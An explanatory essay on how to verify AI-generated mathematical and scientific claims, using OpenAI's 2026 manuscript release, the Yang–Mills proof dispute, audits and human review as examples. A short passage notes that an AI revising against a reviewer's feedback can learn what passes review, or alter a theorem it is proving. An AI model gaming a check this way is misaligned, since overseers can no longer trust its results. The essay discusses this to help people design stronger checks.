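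The starting odds matter just as much. If 5% of the claims were right to begin with, a claim that passed once would have a 33% chance of being right. If 80% were right, the chance would be 97%. A checker can estimate the starting figure from similar claims that someone has already examined thoroughly, but the estimate is often little better than a guess. The pass rates need to come from errors like those in the batch, since reviewers miss some kinds of error far more often than others. The formula also treats every claim as simply right or wrong, and this calculation assumes each claim gets one attempt at passing.

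### Revising until the check passes

AI systems often get more than one attempt. If a system can revise a rejected claim and resubmit it, and each attempt at a wrong claim has a fresh 10% chance of passing, the chance that it passes at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. Right claims almost always pass within a few attempts. Starting again from 30%, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Wrong claims that eventually pass | Chance that a passing claim is right |
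|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 27% | 61% |
| 5 | 41% | 51% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

With unlimited attempts, everything passes and the chance falls back to 30%, so a pass is worthless.

The table assumes that revising never corrects a wrong claim. Good revisions do, so the true figures may be better. They may also be worse, because a system that reads the reviewer's objections can learn what passes review. Eigner and colleagues mention a related problem with AI-written software. When researchers made the tests in a standard benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the programs that had counted as correct failed.

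*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar case. A mathematician called Tang had written an AI-assisted proof that two constructions in algebra give the same result. GPT-6 Pro repaired a mistake in it, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. Another AI tool, OSVerify, then found a different error that broke the proof.

Repeated attempts do little harm when the false pass rate is tiny. If a proof checker accepted one invalid proof in a million, a thousand attempts would raise the risk of accepting one to only 0.1%. So it is reasonable to let an AI revise a Lean proof thousands of times, as long as it can't change the theorem. If it can, someone has to compare the final theorem statement with the author's claim, and that comparison has a much higher false pass rate than the proof checker.

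The simplest remedy is to limit the attempts and report how many the system used. A better remedy is to keep one check out of the loop, so the system never sees that check's feedback, and run it once at the end. In the example, a claim that passed the AI reviewer within ten attempts has a 40% chance of being right. If it then passes an unrelated check of the same quality on the first attempt, the chance rises to 86%.

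### Checks that fail together

The classic evidence that separate checks can share errors comes from software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million inputs.

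On average, each version of the program failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 130 times. Instead, this happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

The students didn't need to copy one another for this to happen, because some inputs are harder than others. The same applies to claims. Let *θ* be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong claim. It is low for a crude error and high for a subtle one. If two checks work separately but find the same claims hard, the share of wrong claims that both accept is the average of *θ*²:

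E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the value expected if the checks were independent. The second is the variance of *θ*, which is zero only if every wrong claim is equally hard to catch.

The 60% in the earlier example could arise if the same wrong claims are hard for both checks to catch. Suppose 70 of the 700 wrong claims are subtle, and each check accepts 77% of those but only 2.5% of the other 630. Each check then accepts about 70 wrong claims, or 10%. About 54 of the 70 that the first check accepts are subtle, so the second check accepts about 42 of the 70, or 60%. This can happen even if the two checks share no code or training data.

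AI models probably share more than that, since developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (The 60% above measures something different, the share of surviving wrong claims that another check accepts.) Larger and more accurate models made very similar errors even when different companies built them, so using models from two companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

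*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the mathematician Nie's AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify found one that affected three places and suggested fixes.

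If each round had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, all twelve would miss it only once in 4,096 cases. Either each round had a much lower chance of finding this error, or the rounds tended to fail together. In both cases, twelve clean reports were much weaker evidence than they seemed. OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, so its method may have mattered more than the model. OSVerify may also have been lucky, and a handful of case studies can't show how often it misses errors that other tools find.

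Eigner and colleagues go further and say that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that a formal statement or script matches the author's claim, because systems that misread the claim in the same way will agree. That is a little too strict. If a panel of models catches some misreadings, its failure to find one is weak evidence of a match. But adding more models of the same kind won't strengthen that evidence much.

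### Choosing the next check

The value of another check depends on how many of the *remaining* wrong claims it accepts. In the example, those are the 70 that the AI reviewer accepted. All three candidates below accept 95% of right claims.

| Next check | Accepts, of all wrong claims | Accepts, of wrong claims that passed the AI reviewer | Chance that a claim is right after passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
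| Equally good, with unrelated errors | 10% | 10% | 97% |
| Equally good, with similar errors | 10% | 60% | 87% |
| Much cruder, with unrelated errors | 30% | 30% | 93% |

The crude check adds more than the good one that resembles the AI reviewer. Another similar check would add even less, because nearly all the wrong claims still in the batch are subtle. It would accept about 32 of the 42 remaining wrong claims and raise the chance from 87% to only 89%.

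After an AI has reviewed a paper, tracing the paper's numbers to the logs or rerunning its code is usually a better next step than asking another AI for a review. If two kernels have accepted a Lean proof, having a person read the theorem's statement will probably add more than running a third kernel.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a case where one kind of check caught what another had missed. People wrote and reviewed formal statements for the theorems of 50 papers in a leading journal. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes, and checked the AI findings by hand. The formal statements for 11 papers were wrong. Another seven papers had themselves left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

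So 22% of the statements that had passed human review contained a mistake. Nobody tried the two checks in the opposite order, so this doesn't mean that AI audits are better than human review. The same source reports that FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for incorrect statements by October 2026, about one for every seven statements.

### Auditing a random sample

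The calculations so far depend on guesses about error rates. A random audit avoids most of the guessing, because it directly measures how many of the accepted results are wrong. The auditor draws some results at random, examines each one thoroughly and counts the errors.

Suppose the auditor checks 60 results from a large batch and finds no errors. If a share *p* of the batch is wrong, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 4.9%, and lower when *p* is higher. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For a sample of *n* results with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

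If one of the 60 is wrong, the limit rises to 7.7%. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 results with no errors, so ruling out a bad batch requires sampling far fewer results than certifying an excellent one.

These limits assume that the auditor catches every error in the sample. An auditor who catches half of them can conclude only that the error rate is below 9.7%. It therefore makes sense to check each sampled result much more thoroughly than anyone could check every result in the batch.

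The sample has to be random because the formula assumes every result had the same chance of selection. If the authors picked the 60 results, or if the 60 were chosen because they looked most interesting, they could all be right while the rest contained many errors. The auditor should also draw the sample after the authors have finalized the batch, so nobody can improve the chosen results before the audit.

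An auditor has to decide what counts as an error before starting. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The error rate was 100% for the written proofs and, as far as anyone knows, 0% for the main conclusions. Which figure matters depends on whether the reader wants to use the proof or only the theorem.

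### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model in a public repository, sorted into 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the top-line results have a Lean formalisation, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI promised to add more formalisations as they became available.

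OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an outdated citation among the changes.

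Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while an Infobae article citing Scientific American credits outside experts. If an internal audit found the error, OpenAI was still checking the manuscripts when it released them.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this isn't an error rate, because OpenAI may not have examined every manuscript and some revisions were minor. One mistake caused all three withdrawals, so they aren't independent failures. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae, and only one had a Lean proof. His review helps other number theorists decide what to read, but it isn't a random audit.

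Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is a well-informed starting estimate, but no one has measured how many of the results contain errors.

The share of accepted proofs that are right also depends on how many problems the model attempted. It worked on about 4,000, and the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose, for illustration, that the model had solved 300 problems and written wrong proofs for the other 3,700. A check with the pass rates used above would accept 285 right proofs and 370 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. With a false pass rate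 of 1%, 37 wrong proofs would pass, and 89% of the accepted proofs would be right.

The real situation is probably better than in either example, because a good model will often admit that it has no proof. But outsiders can't estimate the starting odds without knowing what happened on the unsuccessful problems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. That would rule out many separate attempts at each problem, but Sutherland regards the claim as unverified until other people can run the model. Even one agent could have drafted, criticised and revised a proof many times in a single run, since the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

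A random audit doesn't need any of this information. It should sample families rather than individual manuscripts, because manuscripts in one family may share an error, so 60 manuscripts from 20 families would be less informative than 60 results from different families. If an auditor drew 60 of the 372 families at random and found no errors in their main results, probably no more than 16 families, or 4.3%, would have a wrong main result. This limit is slightly lower than 4.9% because the sample covers a sizeable part of the batch.

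That figure would be too optimistic for the results without a Lean proof. About 25 of the 60 would typically have a proof, and those are much less likely to be wrong. Finding no errors among the other 35 gives a limit of about 8%. An auditor who is mainly worried about unformalised results should draw the whole sample from them.

### An order of checking for such a batch

Sampling estimates how many results are wrong but doesn't identify most of the wrong ones. Someone has to check each result that other people will use, and it makes sense to start with those where an error would do the most damage.

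An error in an obscure place can do a lot of damage. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised to see one spread between manuscripts, Infobae reports. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, notes that family 004 depends on family 010, which was also unverified. If each argument has an 80% chance of being right and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are right is 64%. If a result rests on five manuscripts that each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 77%, before counting possible errors in the result's own argument. Alternative proofs make a result more likely to be right, but only if they don't share the faulty step.

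A rough way to set priorities is

priority = chance of an error × importance ÷ days needed to check,

where importance includes everything that depends on the result. Here is an invented example, with importance on a scale where a small result counts as 1:

| Result | Importance | Chance of an error | Days | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lemma that six other results use | 1 + 14 = 15 | 10% | 2 | 0.75 |
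| Famous conjecture with a Lean proof (a person reads the statement) | 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Famous conjecture without a Lean proof | 10 | 20% | 20 | 0.10 |
| Slightly better bound, without a Lean proof | 1 | 20% | 3 | 0.07 |

The lemma comes first, although hardly anyone would read it for its own sake. The weights are judgements, and two mathematicians could easily differ by a factor of two on one of them. A difference that large could swap the top two rows or the bottom two, but the top two would still rank above the bottom two.

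For a release like OpenAI's, the work could then go in this order:

1. *Fix the version.* Save a copy of the repository and list the main claim of each family. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, so a report can state exactly which version it covers.
2. *Map the dependencies.* For each manuscript, list the other manuscripts it relies on. An AI can draft this list, but a person should check it for the important results, because a missing link could hide a shared error.
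3. *Run the cheap checks on everything.* Build the Lean files, compare statements and axioms, and have an AI reviewer look for specific faults in the other manuscripts.
4. *Read the formal statements.* This covers the 42% of top-line results with Lean proofs. A formal proof may also assume a theorem from an unverified manuscript, so the reader has to check the hypotheses.
5. *Send the rest to experts in order of priority.* If a result has many dependents, it may be worth formalising it in Lean, since everyone who relies on it would benefit.
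6. *Audit a random sample of whatever remains.* Include results that passed the cheap checks, because they show how often those checks miss an error.

Running cheap checks first saves money even if they reject few manuscripts. Suppose an automatic check by an AI reviewer costs $1 per manuscript and rejects 10%, while an expert's reading costs $2,000. If rejected manuscripts go back to their authors without an expert reading, the average cost per manuscript falls from $2,000 to $1,801. Someone has to check quickly for false alarms before a manuscript goes back, which reduces the saving a little.

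Expert reading will still be the slowest part. *What the Machine Invented* lists headline proofs that its study didn't independently check, including one on whether a program can always determine if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It also flags specific steps, such as one proposition in family 002, which gives an expert somewhere to start. OpenAI has since been more cautious with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

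When someone finds an error, the checker should mark every result that depends on it as unverified and look for the same mistake in similar arguments. These steps led to two further withdrawals after OpenAI's sign error. An error in the random sample is also evidence about the unexamined results. If three of 60 sampled results are wrong, the error rate in the rest of the batch could be as high as 12%, and correcting those three doesn't lower it.

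## Decisions that remain with people

Software can check a large batch of claims unattended, but someone still has to decide what the results mean and what to do about them. The tools that Eigner and colleagues built ask no questions once they start. Their framework puts the human decisions at four fixed points instead:

1. *Before the run*, the person states the claims, the conditions for accepting them, and any reading that the software mustn't choose by itself. In the invented abstract about school outbreaks, this is the time to specify that "on average" refers to a population where everyone else is healthy.
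2. *After the tools have run*, the person reviews the readings that the software chose, the claims it split in two, and any code that only partly matches its claim. If the author meant 0.37 as a rounded maximum of *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup>, the version that Lean proved is the relevant one. If the author meant exactly 0.37, the claim is false.
3. *After the fidelity audit*, the person decides what to do about each mismatch between the claim and the code.
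4. *At the end*, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and confirms any doubtful entries in the record of who did what.

The person doesn't have to write code or proofs, but does have to know the subject.

If the author hasn't specified a reading, the software follows a published rule, so it can't pick whichever reading is easiest to confirm. A rule can still be wrong for a particular paper. The statistical rules, for example, don't correct for multiple tests unless the author asks for it. If the school study tested twelve outcomes and reported only one, the Python and R analyses would both return p = 0.02, and only a person who knew about the other eleven would object.

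For large batches, Eigner and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on claims with two readings, partial matches, conflicting tool outputs, inconclusive or refuted results, or critical mismatches. These priorities are sensible, but a claim that every tool misinterprets in the same way will look clean, so people should also check a few clean claims at random. The researchers haven't yet measured how many mismatches their procedure finds or how much time it saves.

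### What the claim means and what it assumes

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory shows why people can still dispute what a claim means after it has a valid proof. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The official Millennium Prize problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only existence. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists said on 10 November 2026 that it was satisfied, after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem.

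The Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit disagrees that this solves part of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) quotes a passage from the official description that excludes proofs of "weak existence". These proofs show that some approximations to the theory approach a limit, but they may establish very little about the limit. The passage makes an exception if other methods establish the limit's properties, but Woit says OpenAI hasn't done this.

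Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee, so Woit's reading isn't obviously right. But the passage is explicit, and anyone who says OpenAI has solved half of the problem should be able to name the further properties its proof establishes. Lean can't settle this because it can't determine what the prize problem requires.

People also have to decide which assumptions to accept. OpenAI's announcement described another of its results as "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles and the forces between them other than gravity. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. Woit is a harsh critic who had taken only a quick look at the manuscript. If he is right about the Higgs field, though, the theorem could be valid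 and still not describe the particles physicists observe.

A checker can test some assumptions against measurements, but whether an approximation is good enough depends on its purpose. For example, treating Jupiter's orbit as a circle is fine for estimating its period but not for steering a spacecraft to the planet.

### Whether a mismatch matters

The person has four options for each mismatch. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, where the Lean code proves a bound that needs one more derivative than the written version, they would be:

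- *Try again.* Ask the AI to prove the written bound in Lean.
- *Accept it with a label.* Note in the paper that Lean has checked only the weaker bound.
- *Change the claim.* Replace the written bound with the weaker one, and say so.
- *Stop.* Report that the bound is unverified and list what is missing.

Accepting the mismatch and labeling it would be enough for readers who want only the final theorem, but anyone planning to use the stronger bound in another proof would need the first option. Software can detect the extra derivative and classify the difference as major, but it has no information about how readers will use the bound unless someone specifies it.

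### Whether the result is important

A proof checker accepts trivial and famous theorems in the same way. Mint reports that Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work. A proof of the mass gap, in contrast, might help explain why quarks bind to form protons and neutrons.

Judgements like these depend partly on predictions, which AI may learn to make well, and partly on what people in a field want to understand. For example, a bound that helps nobody else may still matter a lot to the mathematicians who have spent years asking why it holds.

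The judgement shouldn't rest with whoever is advertising the result. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Fournier-Facio criticised how OpenAI announced a result in group theory. He thinks the company's mathematicians did their best to credit two important recent papers, but its initial press release didn't mention the papers. The omission made it look as if people had been stuck on the problem when they had been making progress.

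### Whether to act on it

How sure someone should be before acting depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Suppose acting on a true claim brings a benefit *G*, acting on a false one causes a loss *L*, and *p* is the chance that the claim is true. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pG* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Here are three invented actions, for a claim that has an 87% chance of being right after two checks:

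| Action | Benefit if right | Loss if wrong | Chance needed | Act at 87%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open classroom windows more often | 10 | 1 | 9% | Yes |
| Refit every school's ventilation | 10 | 30 | 75% | Yes |
| Give pupils a new drug | 10 | 190 | 95% | No |

The checks help estimate *p*, but they can't determine how to weigh a child's side effects against other children's sick days. An average also hides who benefits and who bears the risk.

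Human approval is therefore most useful just before an action that is hard to undo. An agent could reasonably repeat a harmless laboratory measurement by itself, within limits that people have set. But before an agent handles a dangerous organism or changes a patient's treatment, a qualified person should examine the evidence and have the power to refuse. Papers should get a similar check before publication, because other people may act on them. The FARS team let its system write papers without human intervention, but Tang and colleagues explain that the papers required human review and a clear label before being shared outside the project.

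### Who answers for it

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of published work that uses automated methods, and also responsible for its citations. Although an AI system can draft a correction, it has no career or money at stake, while an author can reply to questions, withdraw a paper and lose their reputation over it.

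Authors can meet this responsibility in different ways. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model proved a formula in particle physics after running for 12 hours. Four physicists, including Harvard's Andrew Strominger, then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Nobody could check a million lines of Lean this way, but an author can still take responsibility for such a proof by reading the theorem statement, running independent checks and stating which parts no person has followed.

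A spokesperson told Scientific American that OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of its mathematical results. But OpenAI doesn't seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Outside experts get credit for the explanations they write, but they have to make sure that the results credit earlier researchers, so they could be held responsible for omissions in work they didn't produce. Woit complains that no physicist's name appears on the Yang–Mills manuscript, so readers don't know whom to ask about it.

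Eigner and colleagues would add a report on how the people and the AI worked together. It counts the exchanges in which either side changed the other's next technical step, the scope, or the conditions for acceptance. For the most important exchanges, it quotes the person and lists what each side contributed. They leave out an overall "AI share" because one conceptual correction and thousands of lines of code can't be measured on a common scale. The report can also reveal faults that don't show in the finished work, such as an AI running experiments before anyone had agreed on the design.

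### Which decisions better AI could take over

There are three reasons to keep a person involved, and they won't all last equally long. Some questions have no general algorithm for answering them, today's tools are often too weak, and some decisions need someone who can be held responsible.

No algorithm will ever resolve every ambiguity, but people can't either, so this alone is a weak reason to leave the decision with them. The author has an advantage because they know which reading they intended. A better AI could notice the ambiguity and ask, and the author would then only have to answer one question.

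Weak tools are only a temporary reason to leave a decision with people. At present, people should check experimental designs because AI reviewers may miss absent controls. A journal could find out when this is no longer necessary by planting errors in papers and comparing how often the flawed papers pass AI review with and without a human reviewer. If the person no longer catches anything that the AI misses, their time is better used elsewhere. This could happen soon for some kinds of error, and AI audits have already found mistakes in formal statements that people had reviewed.

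Someone still has to answer for a decision, however accurate the system is. Even a system that is wrong once in a million cases will eventually harm someone, who will want an explanation and perhaps compensation. A society could choose to hold the developer responsible instead of the user, but this would still be a choice about people and institutions.

| Decision | Why the checks leave it open | What better AI could do |
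|---|---|---|
| What the claim means | The paper may not contain the author's intention | Spot the ambiguity and ask |
| Which assumptions are acceptable | A proof takes them as given | Test many of them against data |
| Whether a mismatch matters | It depends on how readers will use the result | Decide, once it knows the use |
| Whether the result is important | It depends partly on what people want to know | Predict its influence on other work |
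| Whether to act on it | People value the possible outcomes differently | Act alone when mistakes are cheap and reversible |
| Who answers for it | A tool can't bear the consequences | Keep better records for whoever does |

### Whether people do the job well

A person who has to approve a result may not examine it carefully. In the 2024 reproduction experiment, teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major coding errors as teams without AI. Over-reliance is a plausible explanation. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* cites earlier research in which people working with AI often did no better than the AI alone, and sometimes did worse because they trusted it too much or too little.

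Other results from the experiment make the explanation less certain. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts found more errors. Teams with a lot of AI experience also seemed to find errors faster than the human-only teams. Both comparisons involve few teams and could be due to chance, but neither fits the idea that using AI simply made people careless. The assisted teams may have lost time to prompting, or used ChatGPT for the wrong parts of the task.

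People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In focus groups after the experiment, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, yet those teams had reproduced the results no faster than the human-only teams. Some participants said they grew tired of prompting. The focus groups involved only 25 people, who already knew the main results, so their accounts are suggestive at best. The experiment also used models that are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but this could encourage people to check less.

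A person who relies too much on an AI's review can find fewer errors than they would alone. Suppose a person working alone finds 50% of the errors in a paper, and an AI finds 40%. If they work separately and the errors they miss are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. But suppose the person reads the AI's review first, confirms everything it found, and then notices only 10% of the errors it missed. Together they find 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46%, compared with 50% for the person alone.

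For this reason, reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They can then read the AI's review, add anything they missed and explain any change of mind. The experiment didn't test this order, and the benefit will be smaller than calculated if people and AI tend to miss the same errors. Reviewing this way also takes more time, so it makes most sense for important claims.

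Reviewers' time is already short. The teams in the experiment had seven hours for one paper, far more than reviewers would have for each paper in a large batch. If software flags 200 claims and each needs half an hour, careful review takes 100 hours. A reviewer with only 20 hours would have six minutes per claim and would probably approve many without much thought. The reviewer would do better to examine 40 claims properly and label the other 160 as unverified.

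Institutions can also test their human reviewers by including a few papers with known errors among those they review. This would show whether their approval is reliable, and it would give them practice at finding errors when real ones are rare. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, and someone has to remove the planted papers before publication.

### Committees, prizes and journals

Several institutions now decide how to handle mathematical results from AI, but they approve different things.

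| Institution | Who decides | What approval means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills committee | Five physicists, led by David Gross | In their judgement, the Lean code matches the claim | For about a month, outsiders couldn't read the written proof |
| Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) | Nine mathematicians and physicists | A company's plan for releasing results follows their advice | Companies can ignore it |
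| Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes | The institute | Experts have accepted a published solution over time | It is slow and covers only a few problems |
| Journals and conferences | Editors and reviewers | The paper meets the venue's standards | Reviewers have limited time |

The Yang–Mills committee has attracted the most criticism. When OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October, it gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to the committee. The members published the Lean code in November and, after further complaints, the manuscript. They said OpenAI had brought them an important claim they hadn't asked for, and they felt responsible for checking it before distributing it.

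This would be a good argument if OpenAI had also delayed its announcement. As a commenter on Woit's blog pointed out, the committee's approach was like publishing a paper's title and abstract while withholding the paper. Newspapers could report the claim, but independent experts couldn't examine the argument for it. The committee's checks were useful, but they didn't require secrecy. OpenAI released its computer science results the same day, along with the AI's output, and an outside group is writing explanations of them.

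OpenAI first approached some of AGMAI's members about an external advisory board, but they created an independent group instead. AGMAI doesn't accept payment, publishes its recommendations and will advise any AI company. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members haven't signed anything that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

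But the group has no power over any company. It called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material, according to Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, but the committee took several more weeks. AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, says that AGMAI also began its initial advice by telling AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts anyway. Independent advice can make a company's choices easier to criticise, but it is weak oversight if the company uses the advisers' names and ignores their recommendations.

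The Clay Mathematics Institute moves much more slowly. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and the solution has won general acceptance. Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a short note and a Lean library. If neither counts as a qualifying publication, the two years haven't started, even though several proof checkers have accepted the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. Two years is a reasonable wait for a million-dollar prize because it gives people time to find a misreading, but it would be far too long for researchers who want to build on a result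 now.

Many journals and publishers already have rules on disclosing AI use. The Leiden Declaration recommends that every mathematics paper include a section on the tools and computing resources its authors used, and that reviewers who use AI disclose it where the publisher allows it. For results from automated methods, it suggests that organisations might require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or an outside review before submission. These requirements are better than disclosure alone, because knowing that an AI wrote a proof doesn't help a reviewer find any mistakes in it.

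### Results that nobody understands

The Yang–Mills committee approved the result while acknowledging that it did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Some mathematicians see no great problem with this. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Kevin Buzzard says that there are already papers with 20 authors in which each author understands only their own part. Computers have also helped with proofs for decades. In 1976, mathematicians used one to check thousands of cases of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Confidence in the proof grew gradually, and almost everyone now accepts the theorem.

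Human understanding doesn't guarantee truth either. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to great applause in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to fix. Proof-checking software is much less likely than people to miss such a flaw.

Knowing that a theorem is true can be very useful even if nobody understands why. Many papers prove results by assuming a generalised version of the Riemann Hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof is correct, all those results now hold without that assumption, and their authors don't have to understand his argument.

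Other mathematicians object that truth is only part of what they want from a proof. The Leiden Declaration, which has more than 2,600 signatories, describes proofs as a source of both certainty and understanding. It warns that automation could permanently destroy some of the understanding in a field. AHM urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to science centred on human understanding.

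This objection is partly practical, because a mathematician who understands a proof may be able to adapt its method to another problem or see that one of its assumptions is unnecessary. The mathematician Hector Pasten told Scientific American that proving the Riemann Hypothesis could complete a dictionary between different branches of mathematics, but only if the proof is correct and understood.

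Defenders of certified proofs are right that if the formal statement is the intended one and the checkers are sound, the theorem is true, even if nobody understands the proof. This argument doesn't extend to claims about nature, because nothing can check them the way a kernel checks a proof. An explanation of why ventilation reduces illness helps researchers predict where it won't, such as in schools where pupils catch most infections on the bus. Without an explanation, they would have to test every new setting separately.

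A certified proof doesn't justify keeping methods secret. It lets other people confirm the answer, but it doesn't show them how the system found that answer or how often it failed. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods, Scientific American reports. Jim Portegies, the mathematician who convened the working group behind the Leiden Declaration, blames commercial interest for this kind of secrecy.

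Buzzard, who accepts proofs that no single person understands, told a Royal Society meeting in October that AI labs are doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reports. Publishing the formal proof would at least let others attempt the rest. According to Woit, other groups were using AI agents to turn the Yang–Mills Lean code into readable explanations within hours of its release. Those explanations need checking too, because an AI can explain a correct proof incorrectly.
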